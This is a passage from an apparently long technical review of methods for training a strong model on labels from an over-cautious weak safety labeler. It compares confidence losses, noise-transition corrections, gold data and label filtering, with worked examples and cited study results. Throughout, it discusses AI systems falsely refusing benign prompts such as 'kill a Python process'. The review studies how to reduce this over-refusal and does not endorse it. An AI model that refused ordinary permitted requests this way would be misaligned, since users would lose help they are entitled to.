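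The student's probabilities may be unreliable for other reasons. Yao and colleagues found that larger students tended to be less well calibrated in the harmlessness experiments in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) reports that, in simulations, a classifier's probabilities became more inflated as one class became rarer. A student's scores from before training don't depend on the labeler, but they can also be badly wrong, as Llama's 85% false-positive rate in Hu's comparison shows.

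No estimate will be exact, so the developer also has to choose whether to err high or low. If the true share is 20%, a prior of 22% puts at least 200 benign prompts above the threshold, while a prior of 18% puts at least 200 harmful ones below it.

### When confidence corrects a false refusal

If a developer avoids the prior by rounding the student's scores at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the outcome depends on the student's initial scores. Suppose again that the labeler flagged 60% of borderline prompts and that the student gives them all the same score. If that score is below 0.5, the combined target is 0.6 × (1 − α), or 0.3 at α = 0.5. If the score is above 0.5, the target is 0.6 × (1 − α) + α, or 0.8. The same loss and labels can therefore leave the student answering all the borderline prompts or refusing them all with more confidence than before.

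The timing matters because α starts at 0. Until it reaches one sixth, the target is above 0.5 even if the student's own score is below 0.5, so the labels pull the student toward refusal. After that, the student's own predictions are strong enough to keep it on its current side of 0.5, so it keeps answering the borderline prompts it still scores below 0.5 and keeps refusing those it scores above. With the warm-up that Burns and colleagues used, α passes one sixth after about 4% of training if its maximum is 0.75, and after about 7% if its maximum is 0.5.

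A longer warm-up gives the student more time to learn the false flags, especially keyword-triggered ones, which it may copy early. Starting the confidence term at full strength is also risky, because a student with a new classification layer may not yet have learned which output means "harmful", and its first predictions could be close to arbitrary. If the student is instead a chatbot with earlier safety training, such as the Gemma model that Lyu and Rahmani used, the term would probably reinforce the false refusals it already makes.

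A threshold based on the true share of harmful prompts can correct over-refusal that a fixed threshold would not. The student in the running example scores borderline prompts above 0.5 but below all the harmful ones, so a threshold that labels only the top 20% as harmful treats the borderline prompts as benign. The result depends only on the order of the student's scores, not their absolute values.

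The correct prior can't fix a wrong ranking of prompts. Suppose the student has learned to react to the word "kill" and ranks 300 benign borderline prompts as more harmful than 300 politely worded harmful ones. A threshold that labels the top 20% as harmful then misclassifies both groups. The confidence loss would reinforce both mistakes, so a developer who uses it to reduce over-refusal should also check the miss rate.

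*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical argument for confidence in general. It derives an upper limit on the student's error that includes the average uncertainty of the student's predictions. Making the student more confident lowers that part of the limit, but other parts can rise, and the uncertainty term is as low for a confident false refusal as for an equally confident correct answer.

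### Later tests

Other researchers have found much smaller gains than the original test did. In EleutherAI's replication, the confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.135). The original results also showed little effect when the labeler and student were as close in size as EleutherAI's.

The best evidence that the student's starting point matters comes from *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by Lang, Huang and Li (2025). They trained Qwen-14B on labels from two smaller models and tested it on three question sets, one about science (SciQ) and two about reading passages. The table shows accuracy in percent.

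| Labeler and dataset | Labeler | Student, ordinary training | Student, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 |

GPT-2 labeled SciQ and BoolQ about equally accurately, but the confidence loss helped the student on SciQ and made it worse than GPT-2 on BoolQ. The likely reason is that the student's own predictions were worse on BoolQ. Ordinary training had brought it to 77.9% accuracy on SciQ but only 65.9% on BoolQ, so on BoolQ the confidence loss reinforced answers that were wrong about a third of the time. With a better labeler, the confidence loss helped on BoolQ too. For refusals, this suggests that the confidence loss would help most on topics where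 the student already recognizes harmless prompts, such as programming.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, included labelers that had learned from one kind of data and then labeled another. One learned from Indian medical exams and labeled questions from American ones. A safety labeler is in a similar position if it learned from ordinary prompts and then labels borderline ones. The confidence loss lowered PGR in six of seven text comparisons, including the two with no shift in the data, and average PGR fell from about 30% to 23%. In the one text comparison where it helped, it raised accuracy only from 26.0% to 26.3%. On images, it raised accuracy on three of four datasets. Jeon and colleagues also ran a harmlessness task, but left out the confidence loss because it didn't fit the models' outputs there.

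Two other studies did test the confidence term on harmlessness, using the reply pairs in CAI-Harmless. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, saw a slight improvement with GPT-2 models. They kept α at 0.2 because the term was unstable in their small batches of 16.

Xu and colleagues got a less favorable result with GPT-2 and Qwen models. The confidence loss beat ordinary training in only one of six pairings of labeler and student on CAI-Harmless, but in all six on a helpfulness dataset. They tried two maximum weights and three warm-up lengths, and reported the best result. Where the confidence loss did worse on CAI-Harmless, the gap was at most 0.4 percentage points. Students were already 93–96% accurate on that dataset with ordinary training, which left few errors to correct, compared with only 66–68% on the helpfulness data.

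The warm-up in that comparison may also be the reverse of the original method's. As printed, the formula puts the rising weight on the weak labels, so the student would begin by learning only from its own predictions. This may be a notation error. If it isn't, the test provides little evidence about how the loss performs with the original schedule.

Neither harmlessness study tests which prior to use when harmful examples are the minority. In a comparison of two replies, one is always the less harmless, so "harmful" isn't a rare class, and Xu and colleagues kept their classes balanced. The only direct evidence on skewed classes is a remark by Burns and colleagues, published without figures, that confidence losses gave negative results on highly imbalanced data.

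Confidence has helped with a related kind of imbalance. Liu and colleagues studied labelers that confuse animals with their usual backgrounds, and retrained students using a confidence-based method. The method substantially improved results on image datasets in which unusual combinations, such as a cow in a desert, were rare, and it did not require knowing which images were unusual. Harmless prompts with violent words are a similarly rare combination, but earlier training may have taught the student to refuse them, a complication that the image datasets did not have.

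## Estimated error rates and gold data

The confidence loss relies on the student's own predictions to overrule false flags. A developer who has measured how often the labeler errs can instead correct for the errors directly. This requires gold data, a small set of examples with trusted labels. The correction methods come from earlier research on noisy labels. Nobody appears to have tried them on a deliberately over-cautious safety labeler, so their effects on refusals have mostly been calculated rather than tested.

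### Class-conditional noise

The simplest model of a labeler's mistakes is class-conditional noise. The labeler flags each benign prompt with the same probability a, the false-positive rate, and misses each harmful prompt with the same probability m, the miss rate. These rates determine the transition matrix, shown here with the overall rates from the running example.

| | Labeled benign | Labeled harmful |
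|---|---|---|
| **Benign prompt** | 1 − a = 0.916 | a = 0.084 |
| **Harmful prompt** | m = 0.1 | 1 − m = 0.9 |

Suppose a prompt is harmful with probability p, given everything the student can tell about it. The labeler flags it either correctly or by mistake, so:

chance of a flag = (1 − m)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − m)p

A student trained on the weak labels learns this chance instead of p. If the developer wants it to refuse when p is above 0.5, substituting 0.5 for p gives the right threshold for its score:

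threshold = (1 − m + a) / 2

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) proved that, with this correction, the best classifier on noisy labels is also the best on correct labels. False flags raise the threshold and misses lower it. If the two error rates are equal, the threshold stays at 0.5 however high they are.

This limits what tests with random errors can show. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a small guard model lost only 0.81 F1 points for every 10% of its training labels that the researchers corrupted, and calls the model robust to realistic label noise. But they corrupted labels at the same rate in both directions, which doesn't move the threshold, whereas an over-cautious labeler's errors do.

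### One matrix or several

With the overall rates, the threshold in the running example is (1 − 0.1 + 0.084)/2, or 0.492. The student scores borderline benign prompts at 0.6, so it still refuses all 1,000 of them. The correction slightly lowers the threshold because the labeler's overall miss rate is higher than its overall false-positive rate, so the labeler doesn't appear over-cautious by these two rates.

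The developer can fix this by estimating a separate matrix for prompts with dangerous-sounding keywords. Suppose every borderline benign prompt contains such a keyword, no everyday prompt does, and the labeler misses 10% of harmful prompts whether or not they contain one.

| Matrix | False-positive rate | Threshold | Benign prompts' scores | Harmful prompts' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts together | 8.4% | 0.492 | 0.60 (borderline), 0.01 (other) | 0.90 |
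| Prompts with keywords | 60% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Prompts without keywords | 1% | 0.455 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

With separate thresholds, the student answers every benign prompt and still refuses every harmful one. The developer has to define the groups by something visible in the prompt, because the true label is unknown for most of the data. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) applies this approach to fairness between groups of people, using separate error rates for each group. In the invented example, the classifier wrongly flagged 30% of benign comments that mentioned gay people and 2% of other benign comments, so the thresholds would be 0.60 for comments that mention gay people and 0.46 for the rest.

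### Correcting the loss

Natarajan and colleagues show that a developer can get the same result by weighting the training examples instead of changing the classifier's threshold. Each flagged example gets a weight of one minus the new threshold, and each passed example gets a weight equal to the new threshold. For keyword prompts, these weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The 600 flagged borderline prompts then count as 150 and the 400 passed ones as 300, which lowers the student's score for them to 0.33. Harmful prompts score 0.75, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the two groups correctly. A developer could weight refusals and answers in a chatbot's training data in the same way, though the theorem covers only classifiers.

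*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two other ways to use the matrix. In forward correction, the student estimates p, the probability of actual harm. During training, the developer uses the formula above to convert p into the chance of a flag and compares that chance with the weak label. After training, the developer drops the conversion and applies an ordinary threshold of 0.5 to p.

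For borderline prompts, the keyword matrix predicts a 60% flag rate even when p is 0, so the student can match the labels without treating the prompts as harmful. With the overall matrix, the closest match is p = (0.6 − 0.084)/0.816, or 0.63. Without any correction, p would be 0.6, so correcting with the wrong matrix slightly increases the student's confidence in its false refusals.

Backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of the matrix, so that on average they equal the losses on correct labels. The weights can be extreme: for a keyword prompt that the labeler passed, the corrected loss is three times the loss for "benign" minus twice the loss for "harmful". Patrini and colleagues generally got better results with forward correction, which needs no inverse.

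One of their experiments used errors about as lopsided as an over-cautious labeler's. They took film reviews labeled positive or negative and flipped 40% of the labels in one class and 5% in the other. A simple network's accuracy fell from 86.7% with the original labels to 58.1% with the altered ones. Forward correction raised it to 80.9% with the true matrix and to 73.0% with a matrix estimated from the noisy labels alone. When they flipped only 10% of the first class, correction with the true matrix raised accuracy from 85.0% to 85.9%. These conditions were favorable because the researchers created the errors with a transition matrix, so the method's main assumption was true.

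### When the labels carry no information

All of these corrections require a + m to be less than 1, which means the labeler flags harmful prompts more often than benign ones. If the sum is exactly 1, it flags both equally often, and its flags give no information about harm. If the sum is above 1, a flag is evidence that the prompt is benign, and a student that refuses prompts scoring above the threshold refuses the wrong ones.

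A very cautious labeler can come close to this limit. The Llama model in Hu's comparison flagged 84.8% of benign items and missed 7.7% of harmful ones, for a sum of 0.925. The corrected threshold of 0.886 lies between the labeler's flag rates of 0.848 for benign items and 0.923 for harmful ones, so a student's scores would have to be accurate to within about four percentage points. In Natarajan and colleagues' analysis of a loss like the backward-corrected one, part of the bound on the student's error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − a − m). That factor is 1.2 for the running example's overall rates, 3.3 for its keyword prompts and 13 for Llama.

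*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) estimated transition matrices for several datasets used to make language models harmless. For BeaverTails, it estimated that 15.4% of safe conversations were labeled unsafe and 11.1% of unsafe ones were labeled safe, which gives a threshold of 0.52. For data made from Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the two rates were 49.8% and 50.2%. These sum to 100%, so by this estimate the labels carried no information about whether a conversation was safe. Zhu and colleagues had split each pair of conversations and labeled one harmless and the other harmful, even when both were harmful. A model trained on these labels was 49.7% accurate on test data labeled the same way.

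### Gold loss correction

The overall algorithm that Patrini and colleagues propose needs no gold data. It assumes that the data includes some examples that certainly belong to each class. It finds the examples that a model trained on the weak labels scores most extremely, and estimates the error rates from their scores. In the running example, the prompts that the model scores as most clearly benign are everyday questions, with a score of 0.01. The method would estimate a false-positive rate of 1% and fail to detect the labeler's caution, unless the developer applied it to the keyword prompts separately.

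Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, introduced gold loss correction, which estimates the matrix from trusted examples.

1. Train a classifier on the weak labels, so that it predicts how the labeler would label each example.
2. Run it on the gold data. Its average predictions for the truly benign examples form one row of the matrix, and those for the truly harmful examples form the other.
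3. Train a new model on all the data, using forward correction for the weak labels and the ordinary loss for the gold ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried counting the classifier's yes-or-no verdicts in the second step instead of averaging its scores, but this gave a highly biased estimate of the matrix. In the running example, a classifier that scores every borderline prompt at 0.6 would flag all of them at a threshold of 0.5, so counting would put the false-positive rate at 100%. The classifier would also flag every harmful prompt, which would put the false-negative rate at 0%. The two rates would then add up to 1, and the labels would wrongly appear worthless.

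The researchers corrupted labels at eleven strengths, from none to all, and averaged the errors. On IMDB film reviews with 5% trusted data, the correction reduced the average error from 49.2% to 25.2% when they flipped labels to the other class, but only from 26.7% to 25.0% when they replaced labels at random. The large gain with flipped labels comes mostly from settings in which more than half of the labels were wrong, where an uncorrected model swaps the two classes. The correction helps less when the labeler satisfies the condition on a + m.

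In another experiment, they used weak labelers: image classifiers that had been trained only briefly. They sampled labels from these classifiers in a way that left only 40% of the labels correct on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. They then trained a new model on these labels. With 1% trusted data, the correction reduced the new model's error rate from 28.3% to 26.9%. With 10%, it reduced the rate from 25.9% to 19.2%. Even without the correction, the model was much more accurate than its labels, probably because sampling had made many of the label errors random.

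### What the gold data must contain

Suppose experts label 100 random prompts from the running example and the developer counts how often the weak labeler flagged the benign ones. About ten of the 100 are borderline benign. A 60% rate estimated from ten prompts has this standard error:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 10) ≈ 0.15

The 95% range therefore runs from about 30% to 90%, and the corrected threshold could fall between 0.60 and 0.90. The student scores borderline prompts at 0.60 and harmful prompts at 0.90, so an unlucky sample could make it refuse the borderline prompts or answer the harmful ones. With 100 borderline benign prompts, the standard error falls to 0.05 and the threshold will probably be between 0.70 and 0.80, where the student would make neither mistake.

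The developer can sample prompts that contain the keywords, but can't sample only benign prompts without already knowing which ones are benign. If half of the harmful prompts contain a keyword, then half of the keyword prompts are benign, and experts who read 200 of them will find about 100 benign and 100 harmful prompts. Their labels also give an estimate of the miss rate for the group, with a standard error of 0.03.

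The sample has to include prompts that the labeler passed. The labeler flags 900 harmful and 600 benign prompts in this keyword set, so experts who checked only flagged prompts would find that 40% of the flags were wrong. That isn't the false-positive rate, and using it as that rate in the formula would give a threshold of 0.65.

Gold loss correction can work with fewer gold examples because it averages a classifier's predicted probabilities instead of counting verdicts. If the classifier scores every borderline prompt at 0.6, ten gold prompts give the right answer, since each score already reflects the labels on hundreds of similar prompts. The estimate is only as good as those probabilities. In one image experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues found that improving the classifier's calibration made no difference, and that using the true matrix of error rates reduced the average error by only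 about one percentage point.

Researchers who use AI models to grade other models' answers face the same sampling problem. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates a judge model's two error rates from gold labels and uses them to correct its overall score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a way to allocate the gold labels adaptively, which narrows the margin of error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when 1 − a − m is small, and that reusing the same gold data for another model assumes the judge's error rates stay the same. A safety labeler's error rates may likewise change on a different mix of prompts, so reusing them there also requires caution.

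### Gold labels with the same bias

Trusted labels can be over-cautious too. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviewed cases in which its guard passed a prompt that a public benchmark labeled harmful. It judged that 77% of these apparent misses were labeling errors, on prompts such as paraphrase exercises, obvious exaggeration and requests to view public information. The paper attributes these errors to annotators who label borderline cases as harmful out of caution. Gold data from such annotators would hide the same errors in the weak labels.

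For example, a labeler might flag 60 of 100 borderline benign prompts and 90 of 100 harmful keyword prompts. If the gold annotators also mark 50 of the 60 wrongly flagged prompts as harmful, only 50 prompts still count as benign, and the labeler flagged ten of them. The measured false-positive rate is then 20% instead of 60%, the measured miss rate is 6.7% instead of 10%, and the threshold is 0.57. The student goes back to refusing borderline prompts, even though the developer has corrected for the labeler's measured error rates.

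Gold labels can also err in the other direction. Some of the doubtful reference labels in *GLiGuard* marked prompts "safe" that its developers thought a guard should flag. Both teams were explaining their own guards' apparent errors, so neither is neutral, but the disagreement is another reason to label gold prompts under the student's own policy. According to *Protect* (2025), many public safety datasets use noisy, keyword-based labels. If used as gold data, these labels would be especially likely to share a keyword labeler's mistakes.

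Zhu and colleagues estimated error rates without gold labels by comparing each text's given label with those of its two nearest neighbors. They assumed that all three texts share the same true label, and estimated the error rates from how often the given labels disagree. Like correction from similar prompts, this method fails when most of the neighbors are wrongly flagged in the same way.

The method also suggests corrections to individual labels, but a human check suggests they could worsen over-caution. Annotators reviewed 1,000 suggested changes to toxicity labels in Civil Comments. They agreed with 73 of the 97 changes from toxic to non-toxic, but with only 342 of the 903 changes from non-toxic to toxic. By their judgment, accepting all 1,000 would have removed 73 false flags and added 561. Classifiers trained on the corrected labels still had better F1 scores on comments that humans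 had rechecked, but F1 doesn't show whether false flags became more common.

### Errors within a group

Using a separate matrix for keyword prompts still assumes that the labeler is equally likely to flag every benign prompt in the group. In the earlier violent-verb example, the labeler flagged 450 of the 500 borderline prompts with the verb and 150 of the 500 without it, so a student that uses the verb as a feature scores the two halves at 0.9 and 0.3. With the group's threshold of 0.75, the student still refuses all 500 prompts with the verb.

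Giving those prompts their own matrix doesn't help. Their false-positive rate is 90%, and if the labeler misses 10% of harmful prompts with the same verb, the two error rates add up to 1, which means it flags harmless and harmful prompts equally often. The labels then can't be used to distinguish "kill a process" from "kill a person", so any correction has to come from gold examples or from what the student has already learned.

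*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) gives the general definition, in which the transition matrix can differ for every input. This describes real labelers better but is hard to use. If a labeler always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, its false-positive rate on each benign prompt is either 0 or 1, and finding out which requires knowing the true label. Developers therefore have to group prompts so that each group is large enough to measure error rates but uniform enough for one matrix to fit.

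Noise-robust losses are an alternative that requires no matrix. Burns and colleagues, who describe weak models' errors as much harder to address than uniform noise, tried one called generalized cross-entropy. If s is the probability that the student gives to the weak label, the loss is:

loss = (1 − s^q) / q

As q approaches 0, this loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. With a larger q, labels to which the student assigns low probability have less influence. Burns and colleagues saw no improvement over ordinary cross-entropy in preliminary tests without full tuning.

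The loss could worsen the effect of over-cautious labels. With q = 0.7, the score that minimizes it for borderline prompts is 0.79, compared with 0.6 for ordinary cross-entropy. This is because the loss treats the less common label among similar prompts as noise, but for borderline prompts that label is the correct one.

### Preference labels and rewards

Several recent methods correct for errors in preference data. Many build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a robust version that assumes each preference is reversed with probability ε:

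corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the given label − ε × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

This is Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss with a and m both equal to ε. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) also assumes a single error rate below one half. A single rate leaves the threshold at 0.5, so the correction can change how strongly the student prefers a reply but not which reply it prefers. If 60% of the labels for borderline prompts favor a refusal and ε is the running example's overall error rate of 8.7%, the corrected preference for refusal rises to 62%.

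Other methods surveyed in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) give less influence to uncertain pairs or treat wrong labels as rare outliers. Neither approach seems well suited to a group where most labels are wrong in the same way.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that the label on each pair of replies is wrong. If the estimate is 0.5, the pair has no influence on training, and above 0.5 training can favor the reply that the labeler rejected. This could in principle correct a label that wrongly favors a refusal. The estimate depends on the replies' lengths, how predictable they are to the model and how strongly the model favors one over the other, so a developer would probably have to add a feature for dangerous-sounding keywords. The method also learns the error probabilities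 from the noisy preferences, so it could treat a consistent bias toward refusal as a real preference.

Correcting for reward errors has had mixed results. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) adjusts GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, for these errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed such corrections for training on tasks with checkable answers, mostly mathematics. Gains reached 6.7 percentage points when error rates were estimated from labeled examples. But the corrections assume class-conditional noise, and forward correction failed even with the true error rates when the wrong labels came from the model's own typical mistakes.

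Zhu and Kang (2026) found in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that earlier claims of successful training on entirely wrong labels relied on data in which some labels were right. After they rechecked the data, a model trained on truly wrong answers did 8–10% worse on mathematics than one trained on correct answers, and improved training algorithms did no better than the basic one. An over-cautious labeler's flags may cause the same problem for a student that already tends to refuse the same prompts, although mathematics is quite different from safety labeling. The only remedy Gupta and Joshi found for wrong reference answers was to check the labels again.

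## Filtering labels with the strong model's own harm judgments

The strong model can recheck labels faster than people can. A developer can show it each flagged prompt, ask whether the request is harmful, and change the training data wherever the answer contradicts the flag. The model makes these judgments before it is trained as the student, whereas the confidence loss weighs the student's predictions against the labels during training.

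### Dropping, reweighting and replacing flags

The simplest way to handle a disputed flag is to drop the example. In the running example, the labeler flagged 1,800 of 2,000 harmful prompts and 600 of 1,000 borderline benign ones. Suppose the judge disputes 90% of the 600 false flags and 3% of the 1,800 correct ones. Dropping the disputed examples leaves 60 flagged and 400 unflagged borderline prompts. The majority label is now correct, so the student answers all 1,000 borderline prompts. The harmful set still has 1,746 flagged prompts and 200 unflagged ones, so the student still refuses all harmful prompts.

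A judge that shares the labeler's bias might dispute only 30% of the false flags. Filtering then removes 180 wrong labels and leaves 420 flagged borderline prompts against 400 unflagged ones. The student's score for the group falls from 0.60 to 0.51, and it still refuses every borderline prompt.

A developer can also keep a disputed flag but halve its weight, or replace it with a "benign" label. For a chatbot, relabeling means replacing the refusal with an answer, perhaps in the style of Zhang and colleagues' FalseReject. The table shows what share of a group's flags the judge must dispute before the student starts answering prompts in that group.

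| Treatment of disputed flags | Borderline benign prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the weight | 67% | Never |
| Drop | 33% | 89% |
| Replace | 17% | 44% |

Replacing disputed labels reduces over-refusal the most when the judge is poor. Even with the biased judge, 420 borderline prompts would stay flagged and 580 would be labeled benign, so the student would answer borderline prompts. Replacing is also the riskiest treatment, because it can make the student answer harmful prompts of some kind even if the judge disputes fewer than half of the correct flags on them. Halving the weight of disputed labels can't do that here, because even if the judge disputed all 1,800 correct flags, they would still count as 900, far more than the 200 harmful prompts that the labeler passed.

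These thresholds assume that disputes fall evenly within each group, which is unlikely if the judge reacts to the same keywords as the labeler. In the earlier violent-verb example, 450 of the false flags were on prompts with the verb and 150 on prompts without it. If the judge disputes only 30 of the 450 but all of the 150, replacing the disputed labels still leaves 420 flags on the 500 prompts with the verb, and the student refuses all 500.

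Having the judge also review the prompts that the labeler passed could catch some of the 200 missed harms. But a judge that accepts 70% of the false flags would probably also call 70% of the 400 passed borderline prompts harmful. Dropping those 280 leaves 420 flagged prompts and 120 passed ones, a worse ratio than before filtering.

### Asking before training

In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) looked for wrong labels by fine-tuning a model on a dataset and ranking held-out examples by their loss, starting with the labels to which the model assigned the lowest probability. This simple method beat more complicated ones at finding real errors in datasets such as IMDB film reviews.

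This ranking would fail on over-cautious labels because the model learns the false flags before it judges them. The table shows the ranking for the running example, using the student's scores from the majority-label derivation.

| Examples | Student's score | Loss on the weak label | Is the label right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 flagged everyday prompts | 0.01 | 4.6 | No |
| 200 passed harmful prompts | 0.90 | 2.3 | No |
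| 400 passed borderline prompts | 0.60 | 0.92 | Yes |
| 600 flagged borderline prompts | 0.60 | 0.51 | No |

A developer who knew the labeler had made 670 false flags might drop the 670 examples with the highest loss. That would remove all 400 correctly labeled borderline prompts and keep 600 of the false flags, so the student's training data would contain no borderline prompt with an answer.

The judge should therefore make its judgments before it trains on the weak labels. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) handles a similar problem by training two models on separate halves of the data and having each write new replies for the other half. This keeps a model from repeating a reply it has memorized. It protects less against a keyword rule, which both models would learn because it appears in both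 halves.

### Selecting labels by what the student knows

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, one of the papers that tested the confidence loss, uses the student's own answer only where that answer is probably right. Lang and colleagues first had Qwen-14B answer questions from ARC, a science exam dataset with known answers. They then trained a classifier on top of the model to predict the probability that it would answer a question correctly, which they call P(IK), for "I know".

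On the weakly labeled data, a question with a P(IK) above 0.8 gets the student's own answer as its label. Every other question gets a label that is 90% its original weak label and 10% a weighted average of the labels on other questions in the batch, with more similar questions weighted more heavily. The table shows the resulting PGR in percent.

| Labeler and dataset | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Selective method |
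|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 46.0 | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 3.9 | −10.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 21.4 | 27.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 44.8 | 59.4 | 70.8 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 17.6 | 32.9 | 40.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 21.2 | 20.9 | 44.6 |

The selective method did best in all six cases, but it also had access to ARC's correct answers, which ordinary training did not. With Qwen-1.8B as the labeler, training the student to predict P(IK), without using the predictions to choose labels, raised PGR on SciQ from 44.8% to 64.4%, three quarters of the total gain. On CosmosQA, this training accounted for only about a third of the gain, so selecting labels mattered more there.

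None of the three datasets concerns harmlessness, and P(IK) may not carry over to it. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the ARC-trained classifier scored 89 at predicting the model's success on SciQ but only 48 on GSM8K. A version for refusals would probably need its own prompts with trusted harm labels. Some of these prompts should be borderline, because a classifier that had seen the student judge only obvious cases could learn that the student is always right.

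### Filtering by the labeler's consistency

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, a paper from the ACL conference, combined filtering with relabeling.

1. The labeler answers each question ten times with written reasoning. The most common answer becomes the label, and its share of the ten is the labeler's confidence.
2. The researchers discard questions below a confidence threshold and fine-tune the strong model on the rest.
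3. The fine-tuned model answers the discarded questions ten times each, and its confident answers go back into the data.
4. A fresh copy of the strong model trains on the combined set.

The table shows accuracy in percent on two mathematics benchmarks. The labelers were Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B.

| Student and dataset | Labeler | Ordinary training | After filtering | After relabeling | Correct labels |
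|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 74.8 | 75.2 | 80.3 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 23.8 | 27.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 48.4 | 62.4 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 11.4 | 16.8 | 21.2 | 21.8 | 19.6 |

Performance gap recovered (PGR) for Llama on GSM8K rose from 7% to 121%, though the gap was only 5.6 points and these results come from the best of several thresholds. Keeping only questions on which all ten answers agreed lowered Llama's accuracy on MATH to 22.6%, below its labeler's. This filter had removed hard questions, reducing average difficulty from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. Relabeling with the student's answers restored some of them, but those answers also had to be filtered for confidence. In one setting on GSM8K, adding all the student's answers lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 78.8%, while adding only the confident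 ones raised it to 81.5%.

A consistency filter is poorly suited to an over-cautious labeler. If the labeler marks "kill a Python process" as harmful ten times out of ten, the false flag passes the filter. The filter would discard prompts that the labeler marks inconsistently, which are likely to include borderline prompts labeled safe. The student needs those examples to learn when to answer.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) avoided relying on a labeler's misplaced confidence by training a small network to estimate, from the labeler's internal state, whether its answer is right. They then kept the labels with the highest estimates. When OLMo2-1B labeled five multiple-choice datasets for a 13-billion-parameter student, the student's average accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 74.7% using randomly chosen weak labels, 75.1% using the labeler's most confident labels,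 and 81.2% using correct labels. They had trained the network on correct answers to a different set of multiple-choice questions, and it became less reliable when the task format changed. The experiments covered general knowledge, mathematics and chess, not harm judgments.

### Tests closer to harmlessness

Shi and colleagues' closest test to harmlessness used the justice part of the ETHICS dataset, with Qwen-1.8B as the labeler. The best threshold raised a 7-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 75.8% to 76.7%, and a 14-billion-parameter student's from 77.5% to 78.2%. Relabeling contributed little. It did not improve the smaller student's best result, and at one threshold it lowered the larger student's accuracy from 78.5% to 77.8%. A student's confident moral judgments may therefore be less useful for correcting labels than its confident answers to arithmetic problems.

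*Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (Asano, Kozuno and Baba, 2025) relabels chatbot replies as safe or dangerous. A language model first sorts the replies into two piles, and people label 50 examples to estimate the share of each class in each pile. A classifier then trains with a loss that accounts for these shares, relabels all the replies, and repeats the process. Its accuracy rose over five rounds, and it was about as accurate with shares estimated from the 50 examples as with the exact shares. Ordinary training on the initial labels performed poorly on this task, as did a method that used only high-confidence predictions.

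The classifier had only a billion parameters, so it was usually smaller than the labeler. The loss also assumes that benign examples in the flagged and passed piles are alike. An over-cautious labeler violates this assumption because it flags most of the borderline benign prompts and passes nearly all the everyday ones.

Ye and colleagues included refusals among their tasks, using a dataset that mixes ordinary instructions with refusals of unsafe ones. A small model supplies unreliable replies to the prompts. It then compares each of its replies with the student's and chooses which to keep, with at most 15% of the data changing per round. Retraining on the revised data worked better than optimizing the student directly on the same comparisons. Performance fell when the researchers skipped the comparisons and inserted the student's replies.

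The safety results measure only how often GPT-4o preferred the student's reply to a reference, so they don't show false refusals. The method also lets the weak labeler reject any correction, and an over-cautious labeler would probably choose its own refusal over the student's answer about Python processes.

### Judging against a written policy

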